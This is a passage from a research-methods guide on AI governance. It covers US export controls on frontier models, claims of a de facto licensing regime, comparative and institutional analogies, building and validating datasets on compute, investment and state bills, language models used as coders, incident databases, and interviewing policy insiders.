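Other legal arguments could lead to the same result. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's outputs might count as controlled "technology" if they contain information needed to develop controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricts the models themselves and never mentions outputs. It also considers sanctions law, which covers some cloud services but exempts "informational materials". Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". They can both be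 right, because the statute plainly lets the department control some technology, and Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit, but it is uncertain whether that authority extends to remote use.

Later events did little to settle the point. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, which let selected organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter still treated their access as a possible export. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of the export bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The letter and the testimony are good evidence of how the government reads its powers, but a court could disagree. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes a customer's lawsuit,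 but the department withdrew the controls a week after the customer sued, so judges may never decide the question.

### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

Some analysts see the June order as part of something larger. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October, refers in its title to a "de facto AI model licensing system". Its main factual point is that the government had still not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner had made the full argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The centre is a think tank that campaigns for its policies, and Conner is its vice president for technology policy. Some of the August article's claims are matters of record and others are inferences:

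| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The government required a licence for two Anthropic models | The letter and Anthropic's account | Established |
| OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | OpenAI's own statement | Established |
| The government later cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | A news report by Axios | Probable |
| OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic | The timing, two weeks apart | Inferred |
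| Developers in general now need approval | Two cases and an unpublished framework | Inferred |

According to the article, no single step creates a licensing regime, but the steps together amount to one. Whether that is true depends on what "licensing" means. If it means that the law forbids companies to release a model without permission, the article doesn't show that this is the case. If it means that companies no longer dare to release a model without permission, the claim is about behaviour, and later releases would be the best evidence. If a company released a model without asking permission and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

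Some evidence also supports a narrower explanation. Rozenshtein cited reports in June that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate concern about cybersecurity. Two interventions within two weeks could be the start of a system or a response to one alarm. Conner's evidence shows that the government influenced when the public got three leading models, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

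### Common faults

The August article also takes one clause out of context. It calls the government's actions a "stark contradiction" of the executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), because the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But the disclaimer begins "Nothing in this section" and covers only the section that sets up the voluntary framework. A later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law, which would include export controls. The government's actions therefore conflict only with the spirit of the order. Defending the government by quoting the same disclaimer as proof that no licensing exists would be the same mistake.

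Outdated text is harder to notice because it looks like current text. Hannes Snellman's copy of the EU rules on general-purpose models still carries the note "Will apply from 2 August 2025", so a researcher should compare it with the consolidated version before quoting it. Researchers should also check summaries and citations against the original. AGORA's database entry *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* labels its summary of the June order as machine-written, and the summary omits the disclaimer about licensing. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) places the rule behind the Anthropic order in title 14 of the federal regulations, but the rule is in title 15.

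People also cite bills as if they were law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. A vote by one chamber does not change the law. Rozenshtein uses the bill properly, as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use. Even that is modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

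The last common fault is assuming that people obey a law because it exists, or that courts will promptly stop officials who exceed it. On 8 June a Just Security article predicted that courts would immediately block any permit system without plausible statutory backing. Four days later the Commerce Department invoked a statute, and the controls lasted 18 days until the department itself lifted them. Similarly, the EU has a duty to report serious incidents, but LawAI says that OpenAI did not report an incident of May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service for distributing software. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. To describe how a law works in practice, a researcher needs records of reports, inspections and fines, or interviews with people who know how it is applied.

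### Comparing jurisdictions

Comparative research asks how several legal systems deal with the same problem. It works best when the researcher compares what rules do, because the same word can refer to different things. Both the EU and the United States have a "threshold" for advanced models, for example:

| | European Union | United States, June 2026 order | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What singles out a model | Training compute, tested capabilities or designation | Cyber capabilities on classified tests | Agreement with the developer |
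| Who decides | The provider at first, then the Commission | The director of the National Security Agency | The developer and the AI Security Institute |
| Can a company decline? | No | Yes, under the order itself | Yes |

A company can work out before it starts training whether it falls under the EU's numerical threshold, but not whether it falls under the American one, because the American tests are secret. A table that recorded "has a threshold" for both would hide this difference. The last row also needs its qualification because the order leaves export controls, which are compulsory, in place.

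Ansari compares the same three jurisdictions and concludes that all of them rely on compute figures that companies report themselves, but this finding fits some of them better than others. It is a fair criticism of the EU and of a 2023 American order that President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025. It fits Britain poorly, because Ansari describes the British approach as voluntary testing that avoids the problem of an outdated threshold. Researchers can guard against overgeneralising by answering the same written questions about every jurisdiction, as Schwab and colleagues did with their codebook, and by allowing "does not apply" as an answer.

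A comparison alone cannot show that one country's rule would work in another. The British institute can test models by agreement partly because developers are willing to cooperate, and a government they trusted less might get nothing from the same arrangement.

### Arguing from earlier institutions

Proposals for international bodies usually start from an existing one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, CERN pools its member states' money for particle physics, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments. The three do different jobs, so the success of CERN is no argument for inspections. A researcher can test an analogy with three questions:

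- Do the two cases share the features that made the institution work?
- Did the researcher look at failures as well as successes?
- Is it known what caused the success?

CERN's openness makes it a poor precedent for a shared laboratory that builds advanced AI. Its physicists publish their results, while a laboratory with dangerous models would have to keep secrets from some of its own members. The IPCC is a better precedent for AI governance, but its full assessments take five years or more, which is too slow for AI.

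People have based detailed proposals for AI governance on the IAEA. Ansari describes one by the researcher Haydn Belfield that has four parts: national rules tied to compute, an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, an agreement on secure chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI.

Nuclear material and compute share some relevant features. Nuclear inspectors keep account of uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and measurable. Ansari gives similar reasons for regulating compute: large training runs need visible infrastructure, suppliers can refuse to sell advanced chips, and operations can be counted. But the same chip can run a climate simulation or train a model, and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. Ansari also finds that the tools a treaty would most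 need, such as meters inside chips, are the least mature, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years to deploy them widely. An agency founded today might therefore wait five and a half to eight years for its main instruments.

Maas distinguishes governance attempts that never got started from measures that existed but did not work. Nuclear history has examples of both. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Iraq later ran a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites, and the world learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A proposal for an AI agency that mentions only today's IAEA leaves out the most informative cases. The Iraqi case suggests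 that such an agency would need the right to visit undeclared data centres.

The hardest thing to establish is why an institution succeeded. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only about nine have them now. Inspections probably helped, but so did American security guarantees, controls on nuclear exports and the high cost of a weapons programme. Belfield's proposal allows for these other causes better than a plan for an agency alone would, because it adds controls on chips and a partnership that might reward cooperation. Nobody knows which factors mattered most in the nuclear case, so nobody can say which of them an AI treaty could leave out.

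The IAEA is evidence that rival states will sometimes accept foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Ansari also concludes from it that equipment for verifying a treaty needs to reveal tampering but does not have to make it impossible. Neither point shows that an International AI Agency could detect a breach with current tools.

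## Building and checking datasets

A lawyer can work out what one statute means by reading it closely, but many claims in AI governance are about quantities, such as how much computing a model took to train, how much money investors put into AI, or how many AI bills legislators introduced. Researchers answer these questions with datasets, and the choices they make along the way can change the answer by a factor of two or more. The work has seven steps:

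1. Define the unit, meaning the thing that gets one row in the data.
2. Choose sources, and write down what they miss.
3. Write a codebook with a definition and an example for each category.
4. Have two people code the same sample without seeing each other's answers.
5. Measure their agreement on each category, and rewrite any rule that they read differently.
6. Publish the uncertainty alongside the data, and number each version.
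7. Keep the dataset up to date, or state when updates stopped.

### Units, sources and codebooks

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) is a collection of laws, standards and similar documents about AI. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that they built it partly because existing trackers tended not to state their criteria for including documents, and many seemed poorly maintained.

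AGORA's unit is the document, but its staff split up the annual American defence authorisation act because it is a huge law with a few provisions on AI scattered through it. Each relevant part gets its own entry, so one act can add many rows, while a short executive order adds one.

A document qualifies for AGORA if it "directly and substantively" addresses AI, and screeners have rules for applying those words. A passing mention in a bill's introductory findings does not count, but a law on automated decisions does, even if it never uses the term "artificial intelligence". Official guidance on applying the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to AI is included, but the Act itself is not, even though it can apply to a discriminatory hiring algorithm. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which runs AGORA, says in its *Documentation* that the archive aims to include all federal laws and regulations on AI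 proposed or enacted since 2020, but that staff collect state and foreign documents only as they come across them. Researchers can therefore use AGORA to count federal AI laws, but not to compare American and Chinese activity.

The codebook has 77 categories, covering risks, harms, methods of governance, incentives and fields of use. The entry for bias, for example, has a definition, a sample clause that requires an audit of hiring software, and keywords such as "fairness". A second coder reviews every document and discusses any disagreement with the first. This catches mistakes, but it cannot measure reliability, because the reviewer has already seen the first coder's answers. Arnold and colleagues therefore gave the same 21 documents to two separate pairs of coders and compared the results.

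### Why 90 per cent agreement can be poor

Raw agreement is a misleading measure when a category is rare. Suppose two coders sort 100 documents, agree on 90 of them, and each mark 10 as relevant. Only one pattern fits those numbers:

| | Second coder: relevant | Second coder: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: relevant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First coder: not relevant | 5 | 85 | 90 |
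| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Two coders might each mark 10 of 100 documents as relevant and agree on how to classify 90 of the 100. If they had each marked 10 per cent at random, they would still be expected to agree 82 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 plus 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44. The total looks reliable because both coders report that 10 per cent of the documents are relevant, but they agreed on only five of the 15 documents that at least one of them picked. Anyone studying what the relevant documents require would get different results depending on whose list they used.

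The agreement score also depends on the statistic. Arnold and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that suits rare categories. For a yes-or-no category, this estimate is 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the coders mark yes. In the example, q is 0.1, so chance agreement is 0.18. AC1 is then (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.88, compared with 0.44 on the other measure for the same coding.

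AC1 is a defensible choice for AGORA, where most categories apply to few documents, but readers should not compare AGORA's average AC1 of 0.83 with a kappa from another study. Scores for individual categories range from 0.43 to 1, so a researcher who relies on a single category needs the score for that category. Dataset builders can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the four counts in a table like the one above.

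When agreement between coders is poor, the remedy is to read the disputed documents, find the rule that the coders understood differently, rewrite it and test it on a fresh sample. Retesting it on the old sample would only show that the coders remember the discussion.

### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes widely used estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One counts the operations that training requires. When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

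training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the analyst counts only the parameters in use.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the percentage of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100 per cent because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Suppose the same developer used 2,600 chips for 100 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed the chips would perform 2.25×10^25 operations, so at 40 per cent utilisation the total is again 9×10^24.

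Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large training runs, which would put the total between 6.7×10^24 and 1.1×10^25 FLOP. So an outsider who knew everything except the utilisation could not tell whether the model was above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. An error of a factor of two either way gives a range from 4.5×10^24 to 1.8×10^25. Such errors are easy to make because, for example, some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts two.

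Epoch AI grades each record by its uncertainty and expects the true value to fall within the stated range 90 per cent of the time:

| Grade | Range | Applied to an estimate of 9×10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3×10^24 to 2.7×10^25 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 9×10^23 to 9×10^25 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 2.9×10^23 to 2.8×10^26 |

Even the best grade, "Confident", does not settle whether this model is above the 10^25 threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a "Confident" estimate of 9×10^24 leaves a 44 per cent chance that the true figure is above the threshold. To be 95 per cent sure that a model is below it, an analyst would need a "Confident" estimate of about 3.3×10^24 or less. This calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty for some models, because the grade also covers figures that developers reported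 directly, so users should read the notes on each model's record.

Estimates of compute from hardware and from operations agree well when a developer discloses enough. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI's *Records* gets 7.7×10^23 FLOP from the hardware and 8.4×10^23 from the operations, a gap of 9 per cent. But few developers disclose that much. The database has a compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models and a utilisation figure for only 63. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

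When even second-hand reports are missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. It warns users to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute affects test scores, because the results would just reproduce the curve.

The database is also not exhaustive. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, it aims to cover most models that were state of the art, highly cited, widely used or historically important. A trend line drawn from it describes prominent models whose size is known or can be guessed. If a company stops publishing details, its models can drop out of the data just as they become the largest.

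Newer training methods make the estimates harder. In an analysis of companies' computing costs, Epoch AI assumed 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for the main training phase but only 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. An analyst will overestimate the total by applying 40 per cent utilisation to a whole run that includes a lot of reinforcement learning, and will underestimate it by entering only the main phase's tokens in the formula with six operations per token.

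Definitions can vary even within one organisation's documentation, such as Epoch AI's. *Estimation* lists compute for later fine-tuning in a separate column, while *Records* includes it in training compute. Counting fine-tuning could push a model at 9×10^24 FLOP over the EU's threshold, which is based on cumulative compute. *Records* also defines a frontier model as one in the top five by compute at its release, while *AI Models* uses the top ten. Epoch AI's *Changelog* helps with such problems by dating revisions. It shows, for example, that Epoch AI began defining its confidence grades as 90 per cent ranges in June 2024, so the same grades may have a different meaning in a study based on an older download.

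### Counting investment

Published totals for AI investment in 2025 range from about $210 billion to $582 billion. The two largest come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Totals for venture capital, which is money for young private companies, are lower. The OECD publishes its own count in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Two news reports, GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* and TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with $163 billion in 2025* (2026), give figures from the commercial data firms PitchBook and Crunchbase, respectively.

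| Source | What the total includes | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, corporate investment | Private investment, acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings | $581.7 billion |
| Stanford HAI, private investment | Private financing of AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million | $344.7 billion |
| PitchBook, in GamesBeat | Venture capital (52.7 per cent of $512 billion) | About $270 billion |
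| OECD | Venture capital | $258.7 billion |
| Crunchbase, in TechBriefly | Venture capital ($166 billion for US companies, or 79 per cent of the total) | About $210 billion |

Much of the gap comes from which kinds of transaction each total counts. Acquisitions account for $214.4 billion of the largest total, but when one company buys another, the money goes to the previous owners and need not pay for any new work on AI. Despite its name, "corporate investment" also excludes what companies spend on their own operations. Stanford HAI reports that Google alone had capital expenditures of more than $150 billion in 2025, and none of the totals in the table would include a data centre that Google paid for itself. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital spending within the EU could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that AI firms raised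 worldwide that year.

The sources also differ in what they treat as an AI company. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025), Stanford HAI uses data from the firm Quid, which finds AI companies by searching company descriptions and websites for keywords. The OECD combines categories from another data firm, Preqin, with its own keyword analysis. A company that starts describing its old product as "AI-powered" may therefore enter the data and have its whole funding round counted as AI investment.

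The problem is worse for narrower categories. Stanford HAI counts $170.9 billion of private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), while the OECD counts $35.3 billion of venture capital. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in a round announced in March 2025, so the OECD's figure cannot include all of it. The OECD may put OpenAI in another category or record the money differently. Until someone has compared the two lists company by company, neither figure is a sound basis for estimating the share of AI money that goes to generative AI.

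A few deals also dominate the totals. In the OECD data, the five largest brought in nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the year's total. The average deal was $35.8 million, while the median was $5 million. A decision about a single company can therefore change a national total. Data firms often add deals late, especially small ones, so the most recent year is usually the least complete.

Comparisons between countries need particular care. Stanford HAI finds that private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's in 2025, while the OECD's venture capital figures give a ratio of 14. Both leave out much of China's state funding. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which is more than all the private Chinese investment it counts from 2013 to 2025. The 23-fold gap therefore does not by itself show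 that China is far behind in total AI spending, and Stanford HAI publishes a warning about this with the data.

### Language models as coders

Coding hundreds of documents by hand takes months, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* covers 684 federal documents from AGORA. A language model scored each one on 24 risks and 14 economic sectors, using a three-point scale: no mention, a brief mention, or a clear description of measures. The researchers calculated breadth, the share of documents that mention a subject, and depth, the share of those that describe measures in detail. For example, 332 documents mention security weaknesses in AI systems, but only 73 of them (22 per cent) describe measures in detail.

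The study also found that finance appears in only 20 per cent of the documents that discuss AI fraud, though experts in a separate survey rated the sector extremely vulnerable to it. This is a good reason to look more closely at finance, but the researchers acknowledge that it is not evidence of a gap in the law. AGORA leaves out general banking and fraud laws, which probably provide much of the protection. The corpus also mixes bills with enacted laws, and gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. AGORA splits up defence acts, which may be one reason 415 of the 684 documents mention national security.

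The reliability of the scores depends on how accurately the model codes the documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents may be enough to choose between models, but they are too few to measure errors on rare subjects. Only 16 of the 684 documents mention the risk that AI will devalue human effort, so a random sample of six would have an 87 per cent chance of including none of them. If the model wrongly found that risk in just 2 per cent of the other documents, it would add about 13 false cases, nearly as many as the 16 in the study's count.

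Errors of this kind are a real possibility. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which presents results from the same project, reports that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document contains governance language. The initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* reports that researchers spot-check the results but have not finished a systematic validation. The study's finding that most documents treat most risks briefly or not at all is fairly safe, because if the model overstates coverage, actual coverage is even lower. The study's ranking of rarely mentioned risks is much less reliable.

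The study's appendix also mistakenly prints the definition of cyberattacks and weapons under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", and the definition of fraud under cyberattacks. Most likely someone swapped two cells while preparing the table. But if the model's instructions contained the same error, the finding about finance and fraud is really about finance and weapons, so the researchers should check those instructions.

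A better validation would have people code a few hundred documents without seeing the model's answers, including plenty in which the model found rare subjects. Researchers can then correct the totals:

true share = (share marked − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a model marks 200 of 1,000 documents as relevant. In the human-coded sample, it found 90 per cent of the relevant documents but also marked 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. The true share is then about (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5 per cent. That is 125 documents, so the model's count is 60 per cent too high. In a larger check, Epoch AI tested a language model it uses to record the number format in which developers trained their models, and found an error rate of 4 per cent on a validation set of 192. But number format is a simple factual category, so the result is little evidence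 of how well a model can judge whether a law addresses a risk "substantively".

### The dispute over 1,000 state AI bills

In 2025 Congress considered barring US states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters often mentioned that states had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) supports this figure. It reports over 1,000 bills for the 2025 session and, citing the tracker of the national association of state legislatures, over 800 for the 2026 session by 20 March.

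In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the bills behind that count. Adler found that roughly 40 per cent were not really about AI, that about 90 per cent of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers, and that about 80 per cent of state bills never become law. Of 1,000 bills, that would leave 600 about AI, 60 with specific requirements for developers, and perhaps 12 that would pass.

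A separate count by the tracking firm MultiState had a similar result. *Patchwork or Consensus*, from the Institute for Family Studies, cites MultiState's finding of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025. States enacted 136 of them, and 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. The institute wrote to rebut the White House's claims about state laws, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, took the same side. But the federation also quotes Dean Ball, then an official in the Trump administration, as saying that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation. His statement is stronger evidence than the federation's own view because he worked for an administration that opposed many state AI laws.

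The large number is a reasonable measure of legislators' interest in AI, but people misuse it as a measure of the burden on companies. The small number can mislead too, because one strict law in California could affect every leading developer, and 26 laws could still contradict each other. Someone who wants to show that state laws form an unworkable patchwork should list the duties that conflict, as Adler suggests.

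Trackers differ because they serve different users. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, runs a tracker that lists only bills that apply to private companies across sectors, as its *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* mentions a 2026 tally of more than 1,500 bills. Counts by subject are more useful to someone who works on one type of rule. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* defines each of its themes and finds 113 bills on consumer protection and 91 on transparency and labelling.

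### Programmes and incidents

The OECD's AI Policy Observatory lists governments' AI programmes by country. Susan Aaronson studied the entries and found that governments had evaluated under 1 per cent of the programmes. A long list therefore shows that a government has announced many programmes, but it is almost no evidence that they worked. Some evaluations may be missing from the observatory, so a researcher who needs to know about a particular programme should ask the agency that runs it or look for an audit.

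Datasets of harm have a different weakness, which is that they miss harms nobody noticed or reported. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, relies heavily on news stories. Journalists are likely to cover a crash involving a self-driving car, but they are unlikely to hear about someone whose application for a flat was rejected by a faulty algorithm, and the applicant may not know that an algorithm was at fault. Coverage is also better in English than in most other languages.

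When a database relies on news reports, a rise in recorded incidents need not mean that AI is doing more harm. If AI caused 1,000 incidents every year and the press went from reporting 5 per cent of them to reporting 10 per cent, the database would grow from 50 new entries a year to 100. Even a real rise in incidents may only mean that more people use AI. To estimate a rate, researchers need to know how much people used the system, such as the miles driven or decisions made, which news stories rarely include.

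Comparing two databases gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one contains 200 incidents, another contains 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 30 per cent of the incidents in the first. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is 150 / 0.30, or 500, while the two databases together contain only 290. But if both rely on the press, they tend to include the same famous cases, so the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low, and the calculation leaves out incidents that never reach the press.

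An incident database is good evidence that a type of harm happens, and its case descriptions can suggest what a rule should prevent. It cannot show which harms are most common. For that, researchers need mandatory reports, insurance claims, or surveys of people who might have been affected.

### What to check before citing a number

- **The original.** Find the table or file where the number first appeared. *Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2026*, an automatically updated web page, describes Stanford HAI's $581 billion as private investment and gives $344 billion as the American share. The second figure is really the worldwide private total, and the American share of it was $285.9 billion.
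- **The unit.** Compare the dataset's definition with the noun in the sentence that will cite it. A funding round, for example, is not spending on research.
- **The date and version.** AGORA had reached version 1.30.0 by June 2026, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) shows, and a count from an earlier version may be impossible to reproduce from the current one.
- **The missing cases.** Ask whether they are missing for a reason connected with the claim, as when the companies with the largest models publish the least about them.
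- **The error range.** Try the argument with the highest and lowest plausible values. If it works with only one of them, the number cannot support it.
- **The coding.** Look for agreement or error rates on the category in question, and for who or what did the coding.

These checks usually change the wording of a claim. For example, "The world invested $582 billion in AI in 2025" becomes "Stanford HAI counts $582 billion of investment in AI companies in 2025, including acquisitions but not what technology companies spent on their own data centres."

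## Interviewing insiders and doing fieldwork

A dataset of laws can show how many rules require companies to report incidents, but not why officials wrote the rules that way or whether anyone follows them. People who worked on a rule often know, and researchers can ask them. Political scientists call this elite interviewing when the interviewees have unusual influence over decisions or inside knowledge of them. In AI governance, such interviewees include officials, legislators' staff and company employees.

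Researchers who rely on documents miss people's motives. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state committees' reports on AI, used no interviews because state officials are hard to recruit, and it acknowledges that the policymakers' personal views remain unknown. Documents also leave out much informal discussion. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design because academic publications do not record how policy circles talk about explaining and contesting AI decisions.

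Interviews can also show how people apply a rule. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with managers in critical infrastructure about staff who use AI tools without approval, a practice that logs, surveys and incident data cannot fully reveal. Managers can describe how their organisation responds, but employees who break a policy have good reason to hide it from them.

Interviews are poor evidence of how common a view or practice is. Interviewees are rarely a representative sample, and in a flexible conversation they do not all answer the same questions. Surveys, including those that ask experts for probabilities, are better for this.

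### Finding people who will talk

A researcher should first list the kinds of people who would know the answer, such as those who drafted the rule, enforce it, must obey it or argued against it, and then look for names in organisation charts and inquiry transcripts. *Interviewing policymaker elites* (Cairney, Williams and Head, 2026) finds that video calls have made interviews easier to arrange, but that officials have strong reasons not to confide in strangers, so access often depends on personal connections. It also warns of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers talk to whoever is easiest to reach or feels least at risk.

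AI studies often recruit interviewees through contacts. The six German officials in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) had all attended a course that the first author coordinated. Only one of them knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI. It is hard to say which way the sample is biased, because agencies already keen on AI may have sent staff on the course, but agencies with nothing in place may also have sent staff to learn. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) recruited 13 policymakers through one contact at an agency in Los Angeles. Both papers disclose how they recruited, so readers can judge the method.

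In snowball sampling, interviewees suggest further interviewees, who often share their views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked people to recommend someone who might disagree with them. Starting separate chains from a regulator, a company lawyer and a campaigner would do more to broaden the range of views. Researchers should also record refusals, because if every enforcement official declines, the study will contain only the views of the people they regulate.

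### Agreeing terms before the first question

Interviewees need to know the purpose of the research, who pays for it, what will happen to their words and how they can withdraw. Universities usually require an ethics committee to review the plan. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a study of how AI test results are reported, obtained approval from the Weizenbaum Institute's committee before its 12 interviews. A think tank without a committee can ask a partner university or an outside expert to review the plan.

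The researcher and interviewee should also agree on attribution:

| Terms | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|
| On the record | The person's words and name |
| On background | The person's words with an agreed description, such as "a Senate staffer" |
| Chatham House Rule | The information, but nothing that reveals the identity or affiliation of the speaker or anyone else present |
| Off the record | Usually nothing, though the researcher may look for the same facts elsewhere |

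People use "background" and "off the record" in different ways, so an interviewer who uses either term should say what it means. The Chatham House Rule is stricter than many people assume. A report that attributes a remark to "an official at the UK AI Security Institute" breaks the rule by giving the speaker's affiliation.

### Asking, recording and coding

Most researchers use semi-structured interviews, in which they prepare a guide but can follow up on unexpected answers. Asking "What happened the last time your agency bought an AI tool?" gets an account with dates and documents that the researcher can check, while "Does your agency ignore the rule?" is likely to get a denial or a complaint. Field and colleagues gave interviewees written definitions of key terms and often asked what evidence would change their minds. Cairney and colleagues suggest rehearsing the questions with another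 researcher.

In some researchers' experience, senior policymakers usually accept recording if the interviewer promises confidentiality and leaves some answers unrecorded. Others speak frankly only without a recorder. The interviewer then takes brief notes and writes a full account immediately afterwards, which is good enough to paraphrase but not to quote at length. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of data quality under EU law, removed identifying details from its transcripts and deleted the audio. This protected the interviewees, but nobody can now check the transcripts against the recordings.

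AI systems can conduct interviews too. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI system or a trained but non-expert person. The AI interviewers asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65 per cent more text from the students in a similar time. AI interviewers are therefore promising for large studies of the public, but officials who hold confidential information may need to trust the person interviewing them.

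Researchers then code the transcripts by theme, ideally with a second coder, as they would code documents. They often stop recruiting at saturation, when new interviews add no new themes. But saturation comes early when all the interviewees belong to the same circle. Even a random sample of 20 has a 12 per cent chance of missing a view that one person in ten holds (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A better test of when to stop is whether people from a different network, or with opposing interests, add anything new.

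### When interviewees hold back or misremember

Some officials have been trained to say as little as possible and answer only the question asked. Cairney and colleagues recommend reading up on the interviewee and the policy beforehand, which saves time on basics and builds trust. They add that a deferential tone may draw out more detail, though an interviewer who never challenges an answer may hear only the official line.

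Company employees may have signed non-disclosure agreements. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that they might censor themselves even with outside reviewers their employer has accepted, because they may fear breaching a confidentiality agreement and because evidence that the company knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. An independent interviewer should expect at least as much caution. Bommasani and colleagues point out that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may not break any law, so a whistleblower law that covers only illegal conduct might not protect an employee who reveals it.

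Interviewers should not press anyone to break an agreement. They can ask about public events and the person's general work. They can also approach former staff, whose agreements may still apply. Insiders are careful partly because speaking out can harm their careers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found such harm in 43 to 57 per cent of its cases, which came from various industries. Those cases involved people who reported wrongdoing, so the figure does not apply to ordinary interviewees.

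A researcher who will need to interview the same officials again has a reason to go easy on them. Cairney and colleagues suggest that interviewees could review a paper before publication. They should be free to correct facts and remove identifying details, but the researcher should keep control of the conclusions. A colleague who doesn't depend on those officials can check whether the criticism became milder between drafts.

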